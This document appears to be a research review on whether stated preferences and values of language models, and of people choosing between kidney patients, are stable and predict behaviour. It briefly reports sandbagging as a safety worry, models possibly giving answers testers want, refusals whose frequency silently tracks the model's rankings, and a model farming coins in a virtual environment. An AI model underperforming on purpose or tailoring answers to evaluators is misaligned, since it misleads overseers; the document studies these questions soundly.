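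Some of Claude's answers are easier to understand as imitations of what people might write in a given context. In Reddit posts, it ranked owing money higher than it did elsewhere and became comparatively favourable to a crash in the US housing market, which many Reddit users hoping to buy a house might also favour. It is hard to see why writing a post would give a model a real preference for debt.

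Models can express preferences that belong to someone else. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various politicians by putting a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" before their usual question. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13. That difference is much larger than any writing task produced on average, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different outcomes. Researchers had already studied assigned roles extensively. Kovač and colleagues described models as superpositions of cultural perspectives in 2023, and studied the stability of their expressed values in *Stick to your role!* (2024). Trhlik and colleagues cite this work as part of the evidence that context and assigned personas shift those values.

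This distinction may explain why the two main studies found different results. In the programming test, the model was asked about its own preferences after the task was over, and they hardly changed. In the writing tasks, the model made its choice within the text, and its preferences changed more. The studies also used different models and task topics, so this is only a possible explanation. To test it, a researcher could have a model plan a Reddit post, then, before it writes anything, ask which option it would choose for itself outside the post. If the answer matches the one it gives with no task, a different choice in the post probably reflects the voice it was writing in. Asking after the post is finished would be less useful, because the model might try to stay consistent with what it had written.

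Even so, the no-task answer may not be the model's own view. Without a writing task, the models wrote in a formal, essay-like style and hedged more than in any other context. This too is a way of writing they learned for a particular kind of request.

The distinction makes little difference to someone predicting what a model will write in news articles, because readers will see the same choices either way. It matters more for an agent acting on its own, which may have no audience to write for, and for anyone who wants to respect the model's preferences.

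### Values in real conversations

Experiments with five writing tasks cover only a small part of what people use models for. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, instead used an automated method to extract the values that Claude 3 and 3.5 models stated or demonstrated in hundreds of thousands of real conversations. It found 3,307 values, some of which appeared consistently across contexts while others varied.

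Comparing models on a list that long is hard. In *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), Anthropic merged the list into 339 broader values and had Claude mark each one as present or absent in 309,815 conversations about subjective tasks, split equally among three models and 20 languages. Anthropic then looked for values that tended to appear together and summarised them as four scales, including warmth versus rigour and deference versus caution.

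Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and deference, while Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and detailed explanation. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, and may come away with different ideas of how good it is.

The differences between models are small compared with those between conversations. On the scale from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 0.38 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random Opus conversation will be more cautious than a random Sonnet one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, but people who write in different languages may differ in other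 ways. The four scales together account for 15% of the variation that remained after these adjustments, as The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out.

These results are compatible with the high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found between languages for GPT-4o. A model can rank outcomes the same way in Hindi and Russian and still give blunter feedback in Russian. Warmth in a reply may be only a manner of speaking, in which case it isn't a value in the sense used here, because a value has to explain choices. Anthropic doesn't know which features of its training cause the differences, or how many of the differences users would want. Training can change a model's choices directly. When Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new questions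 rose from 73% to 91%.

### Changing the interviewer

Anthropic also tests whether its models' preferences stay the same when the wording or questioner changes. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, researchers offered the model pairs drawn from 3,600 tasks, told it to complete whichever it preferred, and ranked the tasks by Elo score. In other versions, they asked casually without requiring the model to do the task, said that other agents would pick up whatever it left, or asked which task seemed most enjoyable or engaging. Correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.73 to 0.89.

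Asking which task seemed most helpful produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.48 with the standard ranking. This is a useful check, because a model that listed the tasks a good assistant ought to like should have given similar rankings for both questions. Random variation also lowers these figures, so they would be easier to interpret beside the correlation between two runs of the standard question.

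Trhlik and colleagues cite this system card as evidence of unstable preferences, but Anthropic describes the preferences in the rewording test as relatively robust. They disagree partly about what counts as the same question. A drop to 0.48 is a large change if "most helpful" is another way of asking what the model prefers, but it is not a sign of instability if "most helpful" is a different question.

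In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 interviewed Mythos Preview about 17 aspects of Mythos Preview's situation, such as its lack of long-term memory. Claude Opus 4.6 held about 50 interviews on each aspect, varying its persona and style. A language model acting as judge rated the answers highly consistent across interviews. Leading questions could sway Mythos Preview somewhat, but it usually kept its main position, and it was harder to sway than early Claude Opus 4 models. It was much less consistent about the probability that its interests matter morally, which it put at anywhere from 5% to 40% in three longer interviews conducted by people.

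Later models have not improved steadily. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) reports that Mythos 5's interview ratings were similar to Mythos Preview's. Mythos 5's answers were reasonably robust to framing, but less so than Claude Opus 4.8's.

A model could also give consistent answers because it has learned which answers its testers want. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi raises this objection to the welfare results for Opus 5, which seemed better than its predecessors at giving the right answers to test questions. In 83% of its interviews, Mythos Preview warned that its own self-reports might be unreliable because they came from its training. Anthropic also found that Claude models began to rate their situation much more positively with Opus 4.5, the first model for which the company's written description of Claude's intended character was a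 large part of training. Anthropic has not shown that this training caused the change, but if it did, it could also make answers agree across interviewers even if they describe nothing else about the model.

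## Checking stated preferences against behaviour

Consistent answers can come from training or from the format of the question, so they don't show whether a stated preference is related to what the agent does. To find out, a researcher has to measure a preference in one setting and look for its effects in another.

A stated preference might relate to a model's behaviour in at least three ways. It might predict what the model chooses in a concrete scenario. It might predict the advice the model gives and the requests it refuses. It might also motivate the model to do better work when success would bring about something it prefers. A model can show one of these effects without the others, just as someone who always picks chocolate over vanilla may not be willing to work an extra hour for chocolate. The effect on effort matters most to people worried about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance,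 because a model can sandbag in pursuit of its preferences only if they affect its work.

### Choices in concrete scenarios

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked models 23 general questions about principles, then gave them situations where those principles applied. GPT-4.1 said it was morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It also said a self-driving car should swerve into one person to avoid five, but not into two people. Gu and colleagues count the last answer as a deviation, because swerving would still save more lives.

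They put each general question in ten wordings to estimate how often a model endorses principle $A$, then measured how far that share moved in the scenarios:

$$D = |P(A \text{ in scenarios}) - P(A \text{ in general questions})|$$

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings but follows it in five of ten scenarios, $D$ is 0.4. On average, $D$ was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 always stated one principle and always followed the other, so $D$ was 1. The comparison excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral, although it did choose between the principles in the scenarios.

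With ten answers of each kind and a true rate of 50% for both, chance alone would produce an average $D$ of about 0.18. The reported averages are twice that, but they also depend on which scenarios the researchers wrote. The researchers changed details such as the number of victims to see when the answer would flip, and a model that consistently accepted one death but not two would deviate in every scenario past that threshold.

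Some of the general questions weren't about the model's own preferences. One was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the scenarios that followed, the model played Peter or Kate and had to say whom it liked. GPT-4.1 picked the more attractive partner as Peter and the richer one as Kate, which is better evidence of a gender stereotype than of the model going against a principle it had stated. When it explained Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and left out gender, much as the shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings.

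Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, ran a larger test called ValueActionLens. They combined 56 human values, such as loyalty and social power, with 12 countries and 11 topics, giving 7,392 cases. In each case, a model rated its agreement with the value and separately chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The rating and the action conflicted in only 14 to 19% of cases, depending on the model.

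Shen and colleagues nevertheless describe the models as poorly aligned with their stated values, because they use a stricter score called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{rejected both times}}{2 \times \text{rejected both times} + \text{conflicts}}$$

This leaves out the large majority of cases, in which a model endorsed the value both times. Scores ranged from about 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, and random answers would score about 0.3.

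GPT-4o-mini had 1,144 conflicts, so a score of 0.56 implies that it rejected the value in both its statement and its action in roughly 740 cases. When it said it disagreed with a value, it chose the rejecting action about half the time, compared with 7% when it said it agreed. Its statements were informative, but predicting its actions from them would have been right about 84% of the time, no more often than guessing that it would act on every value. GPT-3.5-turbo's statements were less useful. In 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts, it said it disagreed with a value and then chose the action that expressed it.

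The "actions" in this test are also only answers to multiple-choice questions. Many of the questions are about decisions in a person's life, such as choosing a family's health care provider, so it is unclear how a model's choice relates to its own conduct. The labels are debatable too. Publicly criticising members of your religious group counts as rejecting loyalty, though a loyal member might do it. As with the dilemmas in LitmusValues, the result depends on the labels and on whether the model has to choose.

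Models can also express different values in long answers than in short ones. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared models' decisions on everyday dilemmas with longer answers in which the models listed arguments, starting with those they preferred. The values behind the decisions correlated only weakly with the values in the early arguments. Asking for ten or twenty arguments instead of five also changed which values came first. The comparison of short and long answers covered five families of small open models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants. That training improved consistency only modestly.

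### Advice and refusals

Advice is closer to what people use chatbots for. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested five leading models from two companies. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs from a list of 72 possible donation recipients, and the researchers used its answers to rank the recipients by Elo score. In separate conversations, a simulated user said they had won $1,000 in the lottery and asked which of two recipients to give it to. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the amounts the models suggested followed their preferences almost as closely (0.80 to 0.91).

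The wording of the questions explains much of this agreement. To measure preferences, Slama and colleagues asked which recipient had "the most positive impact on the world". A model with beliefs about impact but no preferences would recommend the same recipients, and so would a good human adviser. In the $100,000 prompt, they even asked the model to give more to the more useful recipients. The result is valuable for prediction because it shows that a ranking from one conversation carries over to advice in another, but it doesn't show whether the ranking reflects a preference or a judgement about which recipients do the most good.

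The models often refused to choose between recipients. Slama and colleagues asked again until they got a valid answer, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models needed more attempts when a pair included recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The prompt contained no instruction to act on preferences. A user who asked only once and was refused would not know that the model might have answered about a different recipient.

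The reasons for refusing changed as well. When three of the models refused to choose between recipients, their usual stated reason was that the donation was a personal decision. This reason appeared in 96 to 99% of refusals involving the quarter of recipients they ranked highest, but in only 51 to 61% of those involving the quarter they ranked lowest, where the need to stay neutral was cited more often. Preference may not be the cause, because training could lead a model both to rank a politically divisive recipient low and to avoid recommending it. For individual pairs, the two recipients' scores explained only 5 to 31% of the variation in the number of attempts.

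Preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed. Slama and colleagues used BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and had the user promise to donate a $1,000 prize to a named recipient if the answer was correct. Over 9,427 questions, two models were more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred (correlations of 0.55 and 0.64). A third tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, and this trend was statistically significant on a second set of questions. The remaining two showed no clear relationship.

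Even for the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred. The correlation can be 0.64 despite this small difference because it measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not by how much.

The researchers also tried agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over several steps. Each model attempted 53 general research questions and 16 cybersecurity challenges on behalf of its five most and five least preferred recipients. The researchers found no significant differences between the two groups, but they could not have detected small ones. Each model made 800 attempts at the cybersecurity challenges, half of them for preferred recipients. If those attempts were independent and half succeeded, chance alone would often produce a gap of three or four percentage points,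 enough to hide an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

### Working for a preferred outcome

A bigger reward might have a bigger effect. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, outcomes as large as saving 1,000 lives. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they used forced choices to estimate each model's utilities. The outcomes were saving people of different religions or countries, saving animals of different species, and enacting various policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Some of these were easy to predict, such as whether a model would prefer saving 1,000 people to saving one, but accuracy was still 92.1% for policies, which had no such numbers.

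Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. For each comparison, the model wrote one piece for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcome.

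The researchers used the same procedure to compare other pairs of prompts:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Win rate for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are world-class" at the task | "You are skilled" at the task | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

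A win rate of 50% means that the judges favoured neither prompt. The upper end of the interval for preferred outcomes is only 3.6 points above that, less than a seventh of the gain from the instruction to try hard. A preferred outcome clearly helped in none of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the instruction clearly helped in 25. The rates leave out ties, which the judges called in more than half of the comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes. Counting each tie as half a win for each side would bring the result closer to 50%.

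### Could the experiment have missed an effect?

Telling the models to try hard improved their writing, even though the prompts with and without this instruction both promised funding for care at a children's hospital. This is good evidence that the ordinary pieces, written without the instruction, left room for a reward to improve the work. Pieces written for preferred outcomes were still no better than the ordinary ones, with a win rate of 48.6%. The evidence is weaker for translation, where the instruction clearly helped only four of the seven models and had a win rate of 61.8%.

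The judges may have been rewarding length as well as quality, since they tended to prefer longer pieces and the instruction made failure reports 66 words longer on average and essays 17 words longer. But even after Zhou and Ackerman allowed for length, the instruction deepened the arguments in essays and made the recommendations in failure reports more concrete. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, treats length itself as a sign of effort. A preferred outcome added less than one word to the average essay. It added about five words to grant abstracts, compared with 14 for the instruction, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

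The possibility that the models didn't believe the promise is harder to rule out. No sponsor is likely to save 1,000 people because an essay won a competition, and a model may recognise the prompt as a test. The effort comparison doesn't help, because a model can follow an instruction to try hard without believing in any reward. The forced choices don't help either, because they were just as hypothetical but picking an imaginary outcome takes no effort.

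The harmful outcomes provide a partial answer, because quality fell when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals. The models must have taken in the sentence about the outcome, and it changed their work. However, the researchers chose causes that models had probably been trained to avoid, and that training could make a model write worse whether or not it believed the harm would follow. A better test of belief would offer something the model can see happen, such as a choice of its next task in the same conversation.

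The outcomes might also have been too similar in utility. If so, larger gaps in utility should have produced higher win rates, but there was no reliable trend. The 10% of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, at 57.3%. One high group out of ten is weak evidence, though the experiment would be worth repeating with only the most extreme pairs. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference. Preferred outcomes didn't help with programming problems either. Models solved 57.7% of the problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a less preferred one and 57.3% for none.

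Alternatively, a model may have preferences but give every user the same effort, because its training rewards helpful work whatever the stakes. Slama and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their small effects. The model can learn what the user wants from an instruction to try hard, but a reward only indicates what will happen afterwards.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these utilities are not desires that motivate models in the way similar preferences motivate animals, and that preferences that seem misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion fits the evidence for these tasks, although they did not test the most capable models available. The second is less secure, because a model can act on a biased ranking without trying harder. For example, if someone asks it which country should receive aid, it only has to choose one.

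### Choosing what to read

A model might care less about a promise to strangers than about what it is currently doing. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked three Claude models 300 times each what they would like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 favoured AI, creativity and language.

The researchers then built a virtual environment with four rooms of 20 letters each. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could move between rooms, read and answer letters, or wait. In some sessions, the researchers introduced coins after the fourth letter. Entering the favourite room then either cost 20 coins, compared with 2 for the room of criticism, or earned 2 coins, compared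 with 20. The table shows the average share of letters that each model read from its favourite room, over ten sessions per condition:

| Model | No coins | Favourite room cost the most | Favourite room paid the least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

If a model had no preference between rooms, the share would be about 25%. Tagliabue and Dung report notable agreement between what the models said and what they did. This holds for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 when there were no coins. Sonnet 3.7 read about equally from every room, regardless of the preference it had stated.

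The agreement broke down further when the models could earn coins, even though the coins had no stated use. Sonnet 4 read an average of 4.6 letters of criticism and 2.5 on its favourite topics, and Sonnet 3.7 read 5.8 and 2.3. Opus 4 still read slightly more letters on its favourite topics (3.6 against 3.3). The models earned coins by entering a room, not by reading, so some went in and out repeatedly to collect more. Sonnet 3.7 finished with an average of 1,150 coins and described this as a success. In one session, Opus 4 decided to stop visiting rooms to avoid simply accumulating coins.

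The entry costs were too low to support Tagliabue and Dung's argument that reading even 25% of letters from the favourite room shows a strong preference when entry costs ten times as much. Models started with 200 coins, usually had more than 100 left at the end, and had nothing else to spend them on. One payment also gave access to every letter in the room.

The researchers also gave models a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire, with total scores from 42 to 294. Repeated runs of the same prompt typically varied by only about 5 points, but asking Opus 4 to put each answer in a block of computer code raised its average score from 178 to 204. Sonnet 3.7's average rose from 210 to 253 when it had to rate an unrelated dialogue for publication before each item. The answers under any one prompt were mostly consistent with one another.

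### What each kind of evidence has predicted

| Evidence of a preference | What it has predicted | What it has not predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a general principle (Gu and colleagues) | Choices in some scenarios | Choices after details such as the number of victims or the character's gender changed |
| Agreeing or disagreeing with a value (Shen and colleagues) | A higher chance that GPT-4o-mini rejects an action expressing a value it disagrees with | Most of GPT-3.5-turbo's choices on values it disagreed with |
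| Short decisions on dilemmas (Nair and Wang) | The order of arguments in long answers, weakly | Which values small models put first in long answers, with any reliability |
| Ranking recipients by their impact on the world (Slama and colleagues) | Donation advice, and refusals to give it | Accuracy in a consistent direction, or success on agentic tasks |
| Utilities from forced choices (Zhou and Ackerman) | 94% of new choices in the same format | The quality of writing when a preferred outcome was the reward |
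| Naming favourite topics (Tagliabue and Dung) | What Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read when no coins were involved | What Sonnet 3.7 read, or what Sonnet 4 read when other rooms paid more |
| Answers to a wellbeing questionnaire (Tagliabue and Dung) | Answers to the same prompt in new runs | Scores after irrelevant changes to the prompt |

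## Measuring how stable people's moral choices are

Developers also train AI systems on people's choices to predict what the same people would choose next time. Anyone building a system to help allocate kidneys would want to know how often a person's answer today matches their answer next week.

### The kidney studies

Boerstler and colleagues were the first to measure how stable people's choices between kidney patients are. In two online experiments, people made these choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The analysis covers 19 people in one experiment and 52 in the other, all of whom answered at least 300 questions. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six repeated pairs. On one contested pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it, so haste is unlikely to explain why their answers changed.

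Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with many more people. They described each patient by eight features: child dependents, years of life gained, drinks per day, violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were 45 hours apart on average. Most pairs were random combinations of the features, but six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients in a new order each time.

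The repeated pairs varied in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two more, including the pair with the parent who had two convictions, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 404 of those completed at least three sessions. The main results are based on these 404, of whom 132 finished all five sessions.

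### Response stability

Response stability is the share of a repeated pair's presentations on which a participant gave their most common answer:

$$RS = \frac{\text{times the participant chose their usual patient}}{\text{times the pair appeared}}$$

Someone who picks patient A in 8 of 10 presentations scores 0.8. Keswani and colleagues describe the measure as the share of answers that deviate from the usual one, but their formula gives the share that match it, so scores run from 0.5 to 1. The 6 to 20% rate of changed answers is the share that differ from a person's usual choice, and it was much lower on the two easiest pairs than on the others.

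Two answers to the same pair disagree more often than this rate suggests. If a participant picks A with a fixed probability of 0.8, two answers differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A researcher who asked only twice would often record a change of answer from a person whose probability of picking A had not changed. Two runs of a language model can differ in the same way.

The measure also makes erratic people look steadier than they are. Someone who answers by flipping a coin usually won't split their answers evenly, and whichever patient they happen to pick more often counts as their usual choice. On average, they would score 0.66 over six presentations and 0.62 over ten.

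Response stability doesn't show when the answers changed, either. Another participant might pick A both times in the first session and B in all eight later presentations, which also gives a score of 0.8. This person's answers never disagree within a session, but 40% of the pairs taken from different sessions do. For the participant with the fixed probability, the expected rate of disagreement is 32% both within and across sessions. Keswani and colleagues collected the repeats needed to tell these two people apart, but their published results pool repeats within and across sessions.

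### Model stability

Six pairs are too few to show whether someone has started to weigh the features differently. Keswani and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic model to all 60 answers from each session, giving each feature a weight, as in the earlier example with children and convictions. They then had the models from two sessions predict the participant's choices on 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is how far these predictions agree beyond chance:

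$$MS = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the two models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if they were unrelated. Suppose each model picks patient A in 60% of the pairs. Unrelated models would then agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If the two models agree on 85% of the pairs, model stability is 0.33 / 0.48, or about 0.69. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance.

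A score below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the person changed, because 60 answers are not enough to estimate eight weights precisely. Boerstler and colleagues measured the size of this problem by simulating participants who never deviated from a fixed rule. The rule in their larger experiment gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, then broke ties by the number of elderly dependents, and so on through five features. They fitted models to these simulated answers in the same way as to the real ones. The last column below converts their results to model stability, assuming chance agreement of 50%:

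| Models compared | Average agreement | Model stability |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of a simulated participant with a fixed rule | 88.6% | 0.77 |
| Two sessions of the same real participant | 79.6% | 0.59 |
| Two different real participants | 73.4% | 0.47 |

Real participants fell about 20 points short of complete agreement, while simulated participants with perfectly consistent preferences fell about 11 points short. The simulated participants made no random errors, so the 9-point difference could come from either changed preferences or random errors. A better comparison would simulate someone with fixed weights who errs as often as a real participant. A researcher could also shuffle each participant's answers across sessions and fit the models again. If the real sessions agreed less than the shuffled ones, something about the person must have differed between sessions. Keswani and colleagues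 report neither check.

In the table, people agree with themselves 6 points more than with strangers, but the true difference is probably larger. The models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, which makes the fits more precise and raises the agreement between them.

Keswani and colleagues' best evidence of gradual change is that the models fitted to two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Imprecise fitting and random errors should lower agreement equally whatever the gap. But the correlation was only −0.12, so elapsed time accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in agreement. The longest gaps also come only from people who stayed in the study. Some participants probably drifted over the two weeks, but on this evidence the typical drift was small.

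### Which pairs and which people

Participants were less consistent on pairs they found difficult. Keswani and colleagues rated a pair as more difficult the closer the two patients' utilities were. They calculated these utilities using weights fitted to each participant's answers on the pairs that did not repeat. Response stability was also lower among participants who used many features and among those who took longer to answer.

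Keswani and colleagues take these links as evidence that the instability is not just random noise. The links are evidence against misclicks as the explanation. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts that even a person with fixed preferences will be less consistent on difficult choices, because they make more errors when the two options have similar utilities.

The measure of difficulty is also partly circular. Logistic regression gives smaller weights for someone who answers erratically, so all of that person's pairs look difficult. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. They still found a correlation of 0.43 between the utility gap and response stability on contested pairs, so the link between difficulty and stability looks sound.

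Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median of each measure. "Unstable" here means only less stable than the median participant:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | Participants | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began by using more features |
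| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and their weights varied most |

The choices alone can't show whether the people who came to rely on one feature were getting tired or were constructing a preference and gradually settling on it.

For the group that was unstable on both measures, Keswani and colleagues report a strong correlation (0.74) between the session number and how far the weights had shifted. This correlation is not evidence of real change, because they measure the shift as a running total of the squared differences between consecutive sessions. That total can't fall, so it rises with the session number even for someone whose fitted weights vary only because of noise.

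Another problem with the division by model stability is that Keswani and colleagues add up the scores for each pair of consecutive sessions and describe no adjustment for people who missed some. A participant with three sessions and an average score of 0.7 gets a total of 1.4, while one with five sessions and an average of 0.5 gets 2.0 and counts as more stable. Of the 404 participants, 86 completed exactly three sessions. The groups still reflect a real difference between people, because response stability and model stability correlated at 0.65. Missed sessions alone would tend to produce a negative correlation, since they lower the model stability total while the smaller number of presentations slightly raises response stability.

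The people who answered most consistently were no better than others at describing how they chose. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced their choices. The ratings matched the fitted models least well for the two groups with stable answers, who named more features as important than they seemed to use. This difference was only borderline significant, and it did not appear when participants ranked the features instead.

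### Predicting later choices

The error rates matter most to someone training a system. The gap of 16 percentage points mentioned earlier is between the error rates for people who were unstable on both measures and people who were stable on both, using a small neural network. Keswani and colleagues trained the network on 80% of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. The gap for GPT-2 was only 5 points, but it made more errors than the small network in every group. It probably missed what was particular to each person, which would add the most errors for people who were consistent in their own way.

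A higher error rate doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because random answers limit how accurate any predictor can be. If one person gives their usual answer 95% of the time and another gives it 80% of the time, the best possible predictor is wrong 5% of the time for the first and 20% for the second, a gap of 15 points even though neither person's preferences changed. Keswani and colleagues don't compare each group's error rate with this limit, so it's unclear how much of the 16 points better training could remove. The network also had less training data for participants with fewer sessions (about 144 answers for three sessions, compared with 240 for five), and the unadjusted totals tend to put these participants in the unstable groups.

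Some researchers compare models' predictions of people's answers with people's own consistency. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a dataset of over 2,000 people who each answered more than 500 questions. When these people answered some of the questions again, their new answers matched their earlier ones with an average accuracy of 81.72%, with partial credit for close numerical answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that language models imitating these people reached 71.7%, about 87.7% of the human figure.

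This benchmark is useful but not a strict upper limit, because a system could predict people's choices more accurately than they repeat them. For example, if a person picks A with a fixed probability of 0.8, they match their own earlier answer 68% of the time, but always predicting A is right 80% of the time.

Knowing that someone is inconsistent doesn't help much in predicting which patient they will choose. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) used two sets of kidney choices from the same Duke University group, with 30 and 80 participants. They gave three kinds of predictor each participant's stability score as an extra input. Accuracy rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in two, never changing by more than 0.7 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because a stability score doesn't show which patient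 the person prefers. A developer could still use it to decide which predictions to trust.

Keswani and colleagues also tested whether predictions got worse with time. They trained a network on one session and followed its errors through the participant's later sessions. The coefficients from their regression imply these increases in the error rate between the first ten later comparisons and the last ten:

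| Session used for training | Stable on both measures | Unstable on both measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 2 | 3.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 3 | 1.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 4 | 0.4 points | 4.1 points |

Predictions for the unstable group got worse by only a few points, and after training on session 2 they worsened more for the stable group. With another type of network, they worsened more for the stable group after training on session 2 or 3.

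Even these increases may not come from people changing. The latest comparisons include only participants who stayed to the end. If Keswani and colleagues did add up model stability without adjusting for missing sessions, someone with five sessions would be in the unstable group only if their sessions agreed especially poorly. The late answers in that group would then come from the people who were hardest to predict all along. A researcher could check this by comparing each person's later errors with their earlier ones, using only the 132 people who finished. The higher error rate for inconsistent people is a solid result, but until someone runs that check, the increase in errors over time is weak evidence that their preferences changed.

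The high dropout rate also affects the other results, because the 404 people in the analysis are 29% of those who took part, and people who return for several sessions may be more careful than those who leave. But Boerstler and colleagues, who recruited through a different company and kept 52 of 82 people in their larger experiment, also found that people often contradict themselves on hard pairs and rarely on easy ones. This basic finding therefore doesn't depend on one sample.

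### Other moral judgments

Similar instability appears in judgments about sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to cause one death to prevent several. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six such dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In one, a surgeon could kill a patient to provide organs for five others. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The researchers changed the characters' names the second time to make people less likely to remember their answers.

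About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The share that crossed ranged from 8% for the surgeon dilemma to 20% for one about poisonous gas. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared two answers, while Keswani and colleagues counted departures from a usual answer, so the 14% is not directly comparable with the range in the kidney study, even though it falls near the middle. If everyone departed from their usual answer at the same rate, a rate of about 8% would make two answers disagree 14% of the time. Including moves onto and off the midpoint raises that rate to about 15%. With either figure, answers to the dilemmas were no less stable than answers to the hardest kidney pairs.

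The instability also extends beyond contrived dilemmas. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared such dilemmas with two questionnaires about general moral views and found that answers to all of them were about equally stable.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also looked for signs that people had changed their minds for a reason. A reasoned change should last, so they brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. If a person had reversed their judgment of a dilemma between the first two rounds, the odds that they would reverse it in the third were about five times as high as if they had not. Someone who was nearly undecided, with a fixed probability near 50% of giving either answer, would behave this way. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them outside the study had changed their mind, and these people accounted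 for about a fifth of the reversals. People can be wrong about why their answers changed, so the third round is better evidence than these reports.

*Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues, 2017) found moral choices to be more stable. In one study, 122 people gave yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. Their average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66. In two larger experiments, each person made 32 judgments across eight contexts known to affect such answers. People who were more willing than others to sacrifice one person to save several in one context tended to be more willing in the other contexts too, and combining many judgments gave nearly perfect consistency.

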